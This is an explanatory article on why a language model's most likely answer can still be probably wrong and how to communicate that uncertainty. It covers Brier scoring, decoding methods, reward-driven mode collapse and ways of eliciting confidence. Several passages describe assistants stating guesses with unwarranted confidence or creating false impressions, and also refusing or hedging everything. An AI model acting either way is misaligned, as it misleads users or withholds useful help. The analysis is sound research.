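# Communicating a Most-Likely Answer That Is Still Probably Wrong

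## What it means for the best guess to be probably wrong

A best guess is the most probable of the answers being considered, even if its probability is low. When a question has several plausible answers, the best guess can be more likely than any other answer and still be probably wrong. Doctors and mechanics have long had to communicate guesses like this. The same need now arises with language models, the systems behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

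Suppose someone tells an assistant that their laptop shuts down at random and asks what is wrong with it. On that description alone, the chances are these:

| Cause | Chance |
|---|---|
| Worn battery | 35% |
| Overheating | 25% |
| Faulty memory | 15% |
| Power circuit | 10% |
| Something else | 15% |

The numbers are illustrative. Among 100 laptops whose owners all describe the problem in the same words, 35 have a worn battery, 25 overheat, and the rest have other faults. "It's the battery" names the most likely cause, but it is wrong 65% of the time. If all 100 owners bought new batteries on that advice, 65 of them would have spent the money and still have a laptop that shuts down.

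### Leading the field and exceeding 50%

Statisticians call the most probable value in a distribution the "mode". A majority is a stricter standard because it requires more than half of the total. In a five-way race, for example, a candidate can come first with 35% of the vote even though 65% of voters voted for someone else.

With only two possible answers, the best guess is also more likely right than wrong, because the probabilities add up to 100% and the leading answer must have more than 50%. With three answers, any probability above a third can be enough to lead. In general, the best guess among *n* answers can have a probability barely above 1/*n*, which is 20% for five answers.

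Comparing the causes in pairs hides the fact that the battery is probably not at fault. If overheating were the only alternative, the battery would be the cause 35 times out of 60, or 58%. The figure rises to 70% if the only alternative is faulty memory, and to 78% if it is the power circuit. Someone who checks the alternatives one at a time will find the battery more likely each time, and could easily conclude that it is probably at fault. But each comparison considers only two of the many possible causes. Readers who take "most likely" to mean "likely" make a similar mistake.

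Which cause is most likely also depends on how finely someone divides the list of causes. Splitting the worn batteries into those that have lost capacity (20%) and those with one dead cell (15%) makes overheating the best guess at 25%, even though nothing about the laptops has changed.

### The rest of the distribution

An answer distribution is the set of answers a model might give to a question, with the probability of each. A rival is any answer other than the best guess that has a real chance of being right. In the laptop example, overheating, faulty memory and the power circuit are all rivals. The remainder is the probability that none of the listed answers is right, which for the laptop is the 15% under "something else".

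The remainder, "something else", is as likely as faulty memory but needs different treatment. An owner can test the memory, but nobody can order a replacement part for "something else", because it covers perhaps dozens of causes, each with a small chance. It is useful as a warning that even a reply listing all four named causes will omit the real one for 15 owners in 100.

How often a model gives an answer can also differ from how often that answer is right. A model might answer "battery" in 90 of 100 attempts at the question even though only 35 of 100 such laptops have a worn battery. Anyone who took 90% as the chance of being right would then greatly overestimate it.

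Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To check it, a tester collects all the answers given with, for example, 35% confidence and counts how many were correct, which should be about 35%. If only 35% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct, the model is overconfident. Calibration can only be checked across many answers, because one laptop either has a worn battery or it doesn't, and neither result shows that 35% was the wrong number.

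### Scoring a stated confidence

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, can be calculated for each answer. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

If the true chance is *p* and the stated confidence is *q*, the expected score is

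*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

For the battery, *p* is 0.35. Someone who states 35% scores (0.65)² = 0.4225 when the battery turns out to be the cause and (0.35)² = 0.1225 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.2275. Someone who states 90% scores better in the first case (0.01) but much worse in the second (0.81), for an average of 0.53.

| Stated confidence in "battery" | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
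|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| 35% | 0.4225 | 0.1225 | 0.2275 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The bottom row shows the score for taking "It's the battery" at face value. This is the worst score of the five, and worse than that of someone who ruled the battery out entirely.

The expected score equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², where *p* is the true chance and *q* is the stated one. The first term depends only on *p*, so no choice of words can reduce it. The second term is the penalty for misstating the chance. It is zero only when *q* = *p*, so stating the true chance gives the best expected score. If the true chance is 35%, stating 90% adds a penalty of 0.55², or 0.3025, to the unavoidable 0.2275.

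A person can be well calibrated and still know very little. Suppose a battery test flags 40 of the 100 laptops, and 32 of those have worn batteries, compared with 3 of the other 60. A technician who states 80% for the flagged laptops and 5% for the rest is calibrated, and so is a colleague who skips the test and states 35% for every laptop. The colleague's 35% is honest but worth improving, because the technician's estimates are far more useful to the owners and have a better expected Brier score (0.0925 against 0.2275, where lower is better).

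### Where the uncertainty comes from

Whether a best guess can improve depends on why it is uncertain. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, attributes uncertainty to gaps in knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear requests, matters that nobody can settle, and future events. For a best guess with a probability below 50%, the useful distinction is between missing knowledge, an ambiguous question and chance.

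The uncertainty in the laptop example comes mostly from missing knowledge. The laptop already has a definite fault, and the 35% reflects what someone can infer from one sentence about it. A test would move that figure towards 0 or 100. OpenAI gives the example of a user asking for the population of Paraguay. It wants the assistant to search for a recent estimate, and it treats stating the 2022 census figure without qualification as an error because that figure is probably out of date.

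Ambiguity is a different problem. "Shuts down" might mean that the screen suddenly goes black, that the laptop restarts, or that it goes to sleep, and each reading has its own list of causes. Testing the battery won't show which one the owner meant. When a user asks for the roster of "the giants", a name shared by teams in three leagues, OpenAI wants the assistant to ask which team they mean, unless the context points to one. When a user asks about colleges in Rochester, OpenAI prefers that the assistant assume they mean Rochester, New York, and mention the assumption.

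Chance is the uncertainty that remains when the question is clear and the relevant facts are known. A technician who has found a worn battery can still only give odds that the laptop will shut down during tomorrow's meeting. The line between chance and missing knowledge is blurry, because better measurements might narrow those odds, but at some point more checking isn't worth the effort.

"I'm not sure" fits all of these cases, so the owner can't tell from it whether to run a test, clarify the question or accept the odds. It also doesn't distinguish a weak guess from no guess at all. In 2025, OpenAI suggested "I don't know" for when the assistant has no leading guess, and "I think" or "It might be" for when it has one with a decent likelihood of being wrong. One of its examples asks for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin". A hash is a long string of characters computed from a text, and an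 assistant that has neither memorized it nor computed it has practically no chance of guessing it. OpenAI counts a wrong hash with "I believe" in front as a violation, though a milder one than the same hash without those words. The battery guess is much more likely to be right, at 35%, so the owner can use it to decide where to look first.

### What developers ask of their models

*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier AI developers around the world have begun to publish documents about how their models should behave. Two of these documents discuss uncertainty at some length.

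*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Under "calibrated", it asks for a model that "avoids conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". It also asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. A model that gives the battery a 35% probability would violate both standards by saying flatly "It's the battery", because it believes that statement is probably false.

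"The most likely cause is the battery" is harder to judge, since it is true. Another of their requirements is that Claude never try to create a false impression, whether through technically true statements, selective emphasis or "misleading implicature". An implicature is what a listener reasonably infers beyond the literal words. If the owner infers that the battery is probably at fault, a true sentence has produced a false belief. An innocent slip might not break this rule, which concerns what Claude tries to do, but it would still break the calibration rule, which covers the confidence a reply conveys, whatever the intention.

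Askell and colleagues object just as firmly to the opposite failure. They call deliberately vague or non-committal answers "epistemic cowardice" when they are meant to avoid controversy or placate people, and count them as a breach of honesty. An answer about a laptop is rarely vague for either reason, but they also reject "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and argue that an unhelpful reply is never trivially safe. Their model for good help is a friend with a professional's knowledge who speaks frankly.

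Under the more practical test in OpenAI's 2025 text, a model should communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The need grows with the degree of doubt and the harm a wrong answer could cause. The laptop case easily meets this test, because an owner who knew there was only a 35% chance that the battery was at fault would probably test it before paying for a new one. By default, OpenAI wanted the model to express doubt in conversational language and give percentages only if the user or developer asks for them.

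The same edition still contained a 2024 ranking of outcomes, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but it doesn't settle what to do with a 35% guess, because the assistant has to reply before anyone knows whether the guess is right. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. A confident "It's the battery" is then worth −0.6 on average and a hedged version −0.3, so giving no answer is better, at 0. If a hedged wrong answer is worth −0.25 instead, the hedged guess averages about 0.19 and is better than no answer. The choice therefore depends on how bad a hedged mistake is, and OpenAI gave no values. The ranking also covers only replies that give a single answer. A reply that gives the battery 35% and overheating 25% has no obvious place in it.

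OpenAI has since replaced that edition with a version organized around five values, one of them honesty and transparency, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that value includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and the revision drops much of the older, detailed style guidance. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The general duty to be truthful about uncertainty is therefore current policy at both companies.

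A model's behavior can differ from its developer's policy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of what the company's models do, and concedes that training can inadvertently teach behavior that conflicts with it. For example, this could happen if training rewards favored confident answers. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude's behavior might not always match their ideals.

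The standards discourage both stating a guess as fact and refusing to offer one, as OpenAI's examples from 2025 show. In one, a user who gets dizzy on standing up asks what is wrong. "You have orthostatic hypotension" counts as a violation, while the acceptable reply describes this sudden drop in blood pressure as the typical explanation, lists common causes and mentions when to see a doctor. This example comes from the rules on medical advice, but the bare diagnosis also illustrates a guess stated as fact. In another, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. OpenAI rejects both a flat statement of the motive and a reply that it is hard to say and all speculation. The accepted reply gives the reported reasons, adds a possible one, and notes that neither company has confirmed anything.

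Product changes reflect the same two pressures. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for March 2026 describe a ChatGPT model update that reduced both caveats and "overly declarative phrasing".

For the laptop, the overconfident reply is "It's the battery." A reply such as "Many things can make a laptop shut down, and it's hard to know which without an inspection" is true but useless. It would be just as true whether the battery had a 5% or a 60% chance of being the cause, and the owner still wouldn't know to check the battery first.

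## Why language models give the single most likely answer

When an assistant replies "It's the battery", the model behind it calculates, at every word of the reply, a probability for each word that could come next. These probabilities contain information about other possible answers, but most of it never reaches the user because the software has to pick one reply. Some training methods also push the probabilities themselves towards a single answer.

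### From the next word to a whole reply

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the question and the reply so far, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including a marker that ends the reply. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

P(reply) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

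Suppose a model gives very short replies about the laptop, and its probabilities match the real chances. It assigns 35% to "Worn battery", 25% to "Overheating", 15% to "Faulty memory" and 10% to "Faulty power circuit". The remaining 15% is spread across replies that name dozens of rarer parts and also begin with "Faulty". If each word is one token, the first word has a 40% chance of being "Faulty", a 35% chance of being "Worn" and a 25% chance of being "Overheating".

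Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Here it starts with "Faulty" and continues with "memory", which has a 37.5% chance of coming next. The reply "Faulty memory" therefore has a probability of 0.40 × 0.375, or 15%, less than half that of "Worn battery". "Faulty" was the most probable first word only because many different answers start with it, and greedy decoding can't change that word later.

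Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial replies. If it keeps two, "Faulty" and "Worn", it extends both and ranks "Worn battery" (35%) above "Faulty memory" (15%). It can still miss the most probable reply because it may drop the beginning of that reply early. Greedy decoding and beam search are both forms of mode-seeking decoding, which generates text by searching for the most probable output.

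Sampling draws each token at random, according to the probabilities. The software first adjusts these probabilities using a setting called the temperature, *T*. It raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the model replies "Worn battery" to about 35 of 100 owners. Lower temperatures favor the most likely token. At 0.2, the chance that the reply starts with "Faulty" rises from 40% to 62%, and as the temperature approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more equal.

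Sampling gives different owners different answers, but each owner still sees only one. An owner who receives "Overheating" cannot tell that it had a 25% chance of appearing, or that the model gave the battery a higher probability.

### When the most probable output is a poor choice

The most probable output can be unrepresentative, as a biased coin shows. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of ten tosses is ten heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. That sequence has a probability of only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Each sequence of six heads and four tails is about a fifth as likely, at about 0.12%, but there are 210 such sequences, and their combined probability is about 25%. Over many repetitions of the ten tosses, about two thirds will have between five and seven heads.

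Language has the same property because people can word one answer in many ways. Suppose answer A has one wording, with a probability of 20%, and answer B has four wordings, with 10% each. The remaining 40% is spread thinly over other answers. B could be the battery, which a reply might describe as worn, old, dying or due for replacement. The model is twice as likely to answer B as A. But a search for the most probable string of words would return A, because B's probability is split among four wordings.

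*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) documents an extreme case of this in machine translation. The paper describes a search method that always finds a model's most probable translation. Each added token lowers a translation's probability, so the method can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. Stahlberg and Byrne used it to translate 2,169 English news sentences into German. Greedy decoding missed the most probable translation for 73.6% of the sentences, and beam search that kept ten partial translations at each step missed it for 57.7%.

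When Stahlberg and Byrne searched for the most probable translation, the results were far worse than with beam search. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 30.3 to 2.1, and the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. This can happen because each added token lowers a translation's overall probability. A translation of 20 tokens with a 70% probability at each step has an overall probability of only 0.08%, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.1% ranks above it. The problem was worse for longer sentences, and the most probable translation was empty for almost all of those with more than 40 tokens. When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out very short translations, the search tended to return ones only slightly longer than the new minimum.

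Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the models, but Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, put much of the blame on searching for the mode, the single most likely translation. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from models that translated between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. In news text between English and German, the distinct translations in each set of 1,000 together made up only 7% to 9% of the model's total probability on average. For Nepali and Sinhala, they made up less than 1%. For many sentences, all 1,000 translations were different.

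The empty translation was also rare, usually appearing only once among the 1,000 samples if it appeared at all. Eikema and Aziz also found that, on text similar to the training data, random samples matched the length of human translations better than beam search did. They concluded that the mode held so little probability that it was "essentially arbitrary", even where the distribution as a whole was reasonable.

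Whether a model's most probable output is empty depends on the task. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) studied models that produce the forms of a word, such as "walked" from "walk". The most probable output was almost never the empty string, and greedy decoding often found that most probable output. A short factual answer is more like this task than like translating a long sentence, so an assistant's most probable reply is unlikely to be empty. But the problem of synonyms remains whenever one answer has more possible wordings than another.

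### Choosing by meaning

Minimum Bayes risk decoding replaces the most probable output with the one that best agrees with everything else the model might have produced. The software draws *S* sample outputs, compares each candidate *h* with all of them, and returns the candidate with the highest average agreement:

average agreement of *h* = (1/*S*) × [*u*(*y*₁, *h*) + *u*(*y*₂, *h*) + … + *u*(*y*ₛ, *h*)]

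Here *y*₁ to *y*ₛ are the samples, and *u* measures how well two outputs agree. Whether answer A or B wins depends on *u*. If *u* is 1 for identical wording and 0 otherwise, A scores 0.20 on average and each wording of B scores 0.10, so A wins. Eikema and Aziz point out that searching for the mode amounts to using this strict measure. If *u* is 1 whenever two outputs mean the same thing, every wording of B scores 0.40 and B wins. An empty translation scores badly under most measures because it resembles almost nothing else in the sample.

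Eikema and Aziz tried the method with 30 samples per sentence and an overlap score called METEOR. On their test sets, the method averaged 28.8, about level with beam search at 28.6 and well above a single random sample at 22.4. It scored higher than beam search for Nepali and Sinhala but lower for German.

Self-consistency is a simpler method for questions with short final answers. The model works through the question several times, and the software picks the most common final answer, regardless of differences in wording or reasoning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested this voting method on versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using 16 attempts per question. On grade-school math problems, voting improved the score of the base model, the version before any assistant training, by 24%. On TruthfulQA, a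 set of questions built around popular misconceptions, voting made every version less accurate than a single greedy answer, because the attempts tended to agree on the misconception.

Both methods can improve the choice of answer, but they discard the information that an uncertain owner needs. If 1,000 sampled diagnoses include 350 for the battery, 250 for overheating and 150 for faulty memory, the vote returns "battery" and drops the counts. Voting also makes the reply look more dependable than it is. A single sample gives "battery" 35% of the time, but a vote over 1,000 samples gives it almost every time. An owner who asks again to check will therefore almost always get "battery" again, although the battery is no more likely to be the cause.

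### Why right-or-wrong rewards favor the best guess

A language model first learns by predicting the next token in existing text. The standard score is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. On average, the score is best when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If 35 of 100 repair reports with the same description end with a diagnosis of a worn battery, the ideal probability for that diagnosis is 35%.

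Post-training, the stage that turns this base model into an assistant, often uses a different score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a question and a program compares its final answer with the known correct answer. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer earns 0. Training then makes the outputs that earned points more likely.

Imagine training on the 100 laptops whose owners all used the same words. A model that always names the battery scores 35%. A model that names each cause as often as it occurs is right about the battery 0.35 × 0.35 of the time, and so on down the list:

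0.35² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.2175, or about 22%

This model also names the rarer causes 15% of the time, which adds almost nothing to its reward because each one is so unlikely. Its answers match the real chances perfectly, but its reward is more than a third lower.

If a model names cause *i* with frequency *qᵢ* and the true chance of that cause is *pᵢ*, its expected score is the sum of *qᵢ* × *pᵢ*. Moving one percentage point of frequency from overheating to the battery therefore adds 0.01 × (0.35 − 0.25), or 0.001. The gain is the same for every point moved, so the highest-scoring policy never names overheating. Even if the lead were only one point, with the battery at 26% and overheating at 25%, that policy would still name the battery every time. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, states the general rule that if one output alone has the highest reward,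 the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on that output.

A reward that depends only on the final answer also gives a model no incentive to express doubt. "It's the battery" and "My best guess is the battery, at about 35%" receive the same reward. The Brier score, by contrast, penalizes misstated confidence. Penalizing wrong answers can make it better for the model not to answer, but if it does answer, the battery is still the best choice. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in medical diagnosis and propose rewarding a set of answers instead.

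Developers often restrain this effect by subtracting a penalty when the model's probabilities move away from those it started with. Under such a penalty, the best policy has a simple form, which Dymetman uses throughout his analysis:

new frequency ∝ original frequency × *e*^(reward/*β*)

The number *β* sets the strength of the penalty. For the laptop, the average reward for naming a cause is its chance of being right, so the formula gives these frequencies:

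| Cause | Before training | *β* = 0.1 | *β* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn battery | 35% | 74% | 90% |
| Overheating | 25% | 19% | 9% |
| Faulty memory | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| Power circuit | 10% | 2% | under 1% |
| Something else | 15% | 1% | under 1% |

In the last column, the model names the battery in 90 of 100 attempts, although it learned nothing new about laptops in training. The penalty slows the shift towards one answer, but a weak penalty still allows most of that shift.

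Training also favors answers that are already common. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that how strongly training pushes the model toward an answer depends on how far the answer's reward exceeds the average, multiplied by how often the model already gives it. If the model starts by giving answers in their true proportions, the average reward in the laptop example is 0.2175. The push toward the battery is 0.35 × (0.35 − 0.2175), or 0.046, and the push toward overheating is 0.25 × (0.25 − 0.2175), or 0.008. The battery's advantage grows as it becomes more common. Even when two answers earn the same above-average reward, the more frequent one gains more.

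Sinha and colleagues propose dividing the reward for each answer by how often the model currently gives that answer. In theory, the model then gives answers in proportion to their rewards. For the laptop, it would give the answers in the original list 35%, 25%, 15% and 10% of the time. Its score would fall from 35% to 22%, and each owner would still receive one bare answer.

Other kinds of post-training can have similar effects. Human raters tend to favor typical-sounding text, and the developers of Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method, consider this a cause of narrow output. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used three common methods to train models towards one side of value questions where neither answer is wrong, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers,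 the models soon chose that side on nearly all the test questions held back from training, including those on new topics. They also became worse at arguing for the other side when instructed to. Nearly all of this training consistently favored one side, so the experiment tests how far a preference spreads better than it tests how a slim majority grows into a large one.

### How much post-training narrows the answers

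*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured the spread of final answers before and after reinforcement learning. The researchers collected 32 responses to each math question and calculated the entropy of the answers. Entropy is 0 when all the answers agree, about 0.69 when they split evenly between two, and about 1.39 when they split evenly among four. Entropy fell in every comparison. For ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66 while accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. For the larger DAPO-32B, entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61 while accuracy rose from 43.0% to 61.3%.

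Varied wording can hide this change. In both of those models, average uncertainty about the next token rose even as the final answers became more alike. Someone who reads several replies might therefore see different explanations and miss that nearly all of them reach the same conclusion.

Part of the narrowing is improvement, because a model that is right more often makes fewer different mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate this effect from real narrowing. They compared the meanings of 16 outputs per prompt across 15 tasks and found that the fully trained versions of Olmo 3 kept only 34% to 38% of the base model's variety. When they looked only at correct outputs, 57% to 64% of the loss remained on math problems, so most of it was real narrowing. The share that remained was 83% on a test of following formatting instructions, but less than 10% on one set of programming problems.

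Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, attribute more of the change in answer variety to accuracy. They trained a small model on grade-school math with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and trained a second copy to imitate its own shortest correct solutions. GRPO reduced the number of different answers in 32 attempts by 1.3 on average, while imitation increased it by about 0.6. But GRPO also made the model more accurate, and when they compared equal numbers of wrong answers from each copy, the difference in variety shrank to between 2% and 3%. They add that other studies disagree on whether GRPO raises or lowers the uncertainty of a model's output.

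Supervised fine-tuning, rather than reinforcement learning, is sometimes the main cause of lost variety. In the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues traced a 62% loss of variety to supervised fine-tuning on text from two other models, and later reinforcement learning restored a little. Versions that received only reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's variety, although they were much less accurate than the fully trained model. These results are hard to explain by right-or-wrong rewards alone.

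Another way to detect narrowing is to give a model many attempts at each question and count the questions it solves at least once. A model that has lost its less common answers should do worse on this count. *EliteReplay* (2026) reports this count for BIRD, a set of questions that a model answers by writing database queries. The base model solved 73.6% of them at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a single attempt from 25.3% to between 52% and 56%, but with most methods the share solved in 128 attempts fell to 68% or 69%. With two methods the share was 73.7% and 74.8%, so accuracy can rise by a large amount without this loss.

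Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that much of the loss of diversity came from training for too long. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, single-attempt accuracy on two hard math tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems that the model had not yet solved in eight attempts, the share solved within 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Ordinary training also let the model solve some problems it could not solve before, which counts against the view that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

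Most of these experiments use math or programming problems, where the question contains everything needed to find the answer. Training should then make the model concentrate on the right answer. But the laptop owner's description doesn't contain enough to identify the fault, so naming the battery more often can raise accuracy to at most 35%.

The closest evidence for such cases comes from questions that models can't yet solve. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), the entropy of answers over 256 responses fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the original model almost never got right. On the harder questions, the trained models often settled on a wrong answer. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) saw the variety of answers shrink during training even on questions that the model had never answered correctly.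 Their training method makes no direct change to the answers when every attempt at a question earns 0 points, so they concluded that the narrowing had spread from questions the model had already solved. A model could therefore start giving every owner the same diagnosis even if its training included no questions about laptops.

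## Estimating the probability of the best guess and of its rivals

An owner who reads "It's the battery" learns nothing about the 35%. Someone has to get that number out of the model, along with the chances of overheating and the other rivals. There are several ways to do so, listed here from cheapest to most expensive:

| Method | Cost | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Read the token probabilities | No extra text | How likely the model is to produce those words |
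| Ask for a confidence figure | A few extra words | What the model states about one answer |
| Ask for the top few answers with a probability each | One longer reply | What the model states about competing answers |
| Ask for several responses with probabilities (Verbalized Sampling) | One longer reply, or a few | How common the model takes each response to be |
| Sample many replies, group them by meaning and count | 20 replies or more | How often the model gives each answer |

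Each of these is a proxy for the chance that an answer is right, and is useful only as far as it tracks that chance. Researchers check this on questions with known answers, mostly with two measures. To compute expected calibration error, they sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. AUROC, which measures ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that stated 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC, although its figures would be nearly useless as probabilities.

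### Reading token probabilities

If the possible answers are fixed in advance, the software can number them, ask the model to reply with a number, and read the probability of each digit. For the laptop, "1" might stand for the battery and "5" for something else. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues did this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) for 1,000 factual questions with four options each, using GPT-4o and three other models.

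They then corrected the probabilities by temperature scaling, which applies the formula behind the temperature setting in sampling to the confidence figures instead of the choice of words. The software tries different temperatures on a separate set of questions with known answers and keeps the one with the lowest calibration error. At a temperature of 2, for example, probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% become 59%, 26% and 15%. Temperature scaling can fix an inflated figure, but it can't fix a wrong best guess because it never changes the order of the answers.

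A model's raw probabilities are usually more accurate before post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models with their base versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The calibration error was between 4 and 10 percentage points for the base models and between 11 and 42 for the post-trained models, although the post-trained models answered more questions correctly. These errors were calculated from the probabilities of all four options, so they cover the rivals as well as the best guess.

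Token probabilities are harder to use for open questions, because one answer can be worded in many ways and several answers can begin with the same word, such as "Faulty". One method, P(True), avoids this by showing the model a proposed answer, asking whether it is true, and reading the probability of the token "True". That probability applies to the answer rather than to one wording of it. But many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, which leaves only methods that use the model's ordinary text output.

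### Asking for a confidence figure

An assistant's verbalized confidence is the number it gives when asked how confident it is, from 0% to 100%, that the battery is at fault. In early work described in *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually on a multiple of 5. A model that answered in that range would overstate the battery's 35% probability by at least 45 points.

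*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models still tend to round their confidence to multiples of 5, though only 61.1% of the figures from reasoning models were multiples of 5. This rounding is a small problem, since 35% is a multiple of 5. A more serious problem is that confidence falls too slowly as questions get harder. In one test, an estimate counted as right if it fell within a set margin of the true answer. With a margin of 20 years, models stated 80.5% confidence on average and were right 92.0% of the time, so they were too cautious. As the margin narrowed, their confidence didn't fall enough to match their accuracy.

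Researchers disagree about whether such a figure reflects what the model knows. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that the figure is just more generated text, because models have learned how people express confidence and not how often those people are right. Two experiments suggest that this claim is too strong. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash the same 99 trivia questions. Confidence stated along with the answer had an AUROC of 0.937 for Sonnet and 0.956 for DeepSeek, so right answers nearly always had higher figures than wrong ones. But the models made only eight and nine mistakes, too few to show much about weak guesses.

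Kumaran and colleagues had each model rate its own answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did. But they helped predict which questions the model would decline to answer when it had the option, even after the researchers controlled for the token probabilities, so the ratings must carry some information that the token probabilities lack.

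#### Who gave the answer

Models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with an answer, presented either as the assistant's earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. On MMLU, the six open models' probability estimates for the same answer were 18 points higher on average when it appeared as their own. When the models chose from labels ranging from "very low" to "very high", the gap was 27 points. For GPT-5.2, the gaps were 11 and 22 points. The effect also appeared on math problems and on questions without listed options.

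The direction is surprising because assistants are known for agreeing with their users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. Their remedy is to put the answer in the user's message before asking for a confidence figure. For the laptop, this means starting a new conversation with "Someone suggests a worn battery. How likely is that to be right?" The remedy lowered the calibration error of the percentages by 18 points on average, without retraining.

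#### How the question is put

The stated probability also depends on how the request is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked again with two other wordings, one for the probability that it was right and one for the probability that it was wrong, which they subtracted from 100%. The probabilities changed by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4% to 9% of them crossed an 80% threshold. A shift of 8 points would nearly erase the battery's 10-point lead over overheating.

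*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models. Most gave similar figures when the wording of the prompt or the answer changed but its meaning didn't. But most also gave similar figures to answers with different meanings, which is a serious flaw in a method for comparing rivals.

Standard tests can miss this flaw, as Xia and colleagues showed with a simulation. Their estimator based its confidence only on how hard each question was and ignored the answer, yet it had a good calibration error (0.01) and a good AUROC (0.83). Such an estimator would give the battery, overheating and faulty memory the same confidence. A model can therefore get a good AUROC across many questions by separating easy questions from hard ones, even if it can't rank competing answers to one question.

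### Asking for several answers at once

To compare rivals directly, a user can ask for them together, as in "Give the four most likely causes, with a probability for each." Researchers call this a top-K prompt, where K is the number of answers. The model has to name alternatives and divide the probability among them, rather than judge a single cause alone.

Jhang's review of earlier work suggests this often helps. Xiong and colleagues found that it reduced calibration error. Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that asking GPT-4 for four candidates rather than one reduced the error on two sets of questions but increased it on a third. In 2025, Wang and colleagues asked for probabilities that add up to 100%. This improved calibration on several sets of questions with fixed answers, especially for smaller models, but worsened it for one small model on olympiad math.

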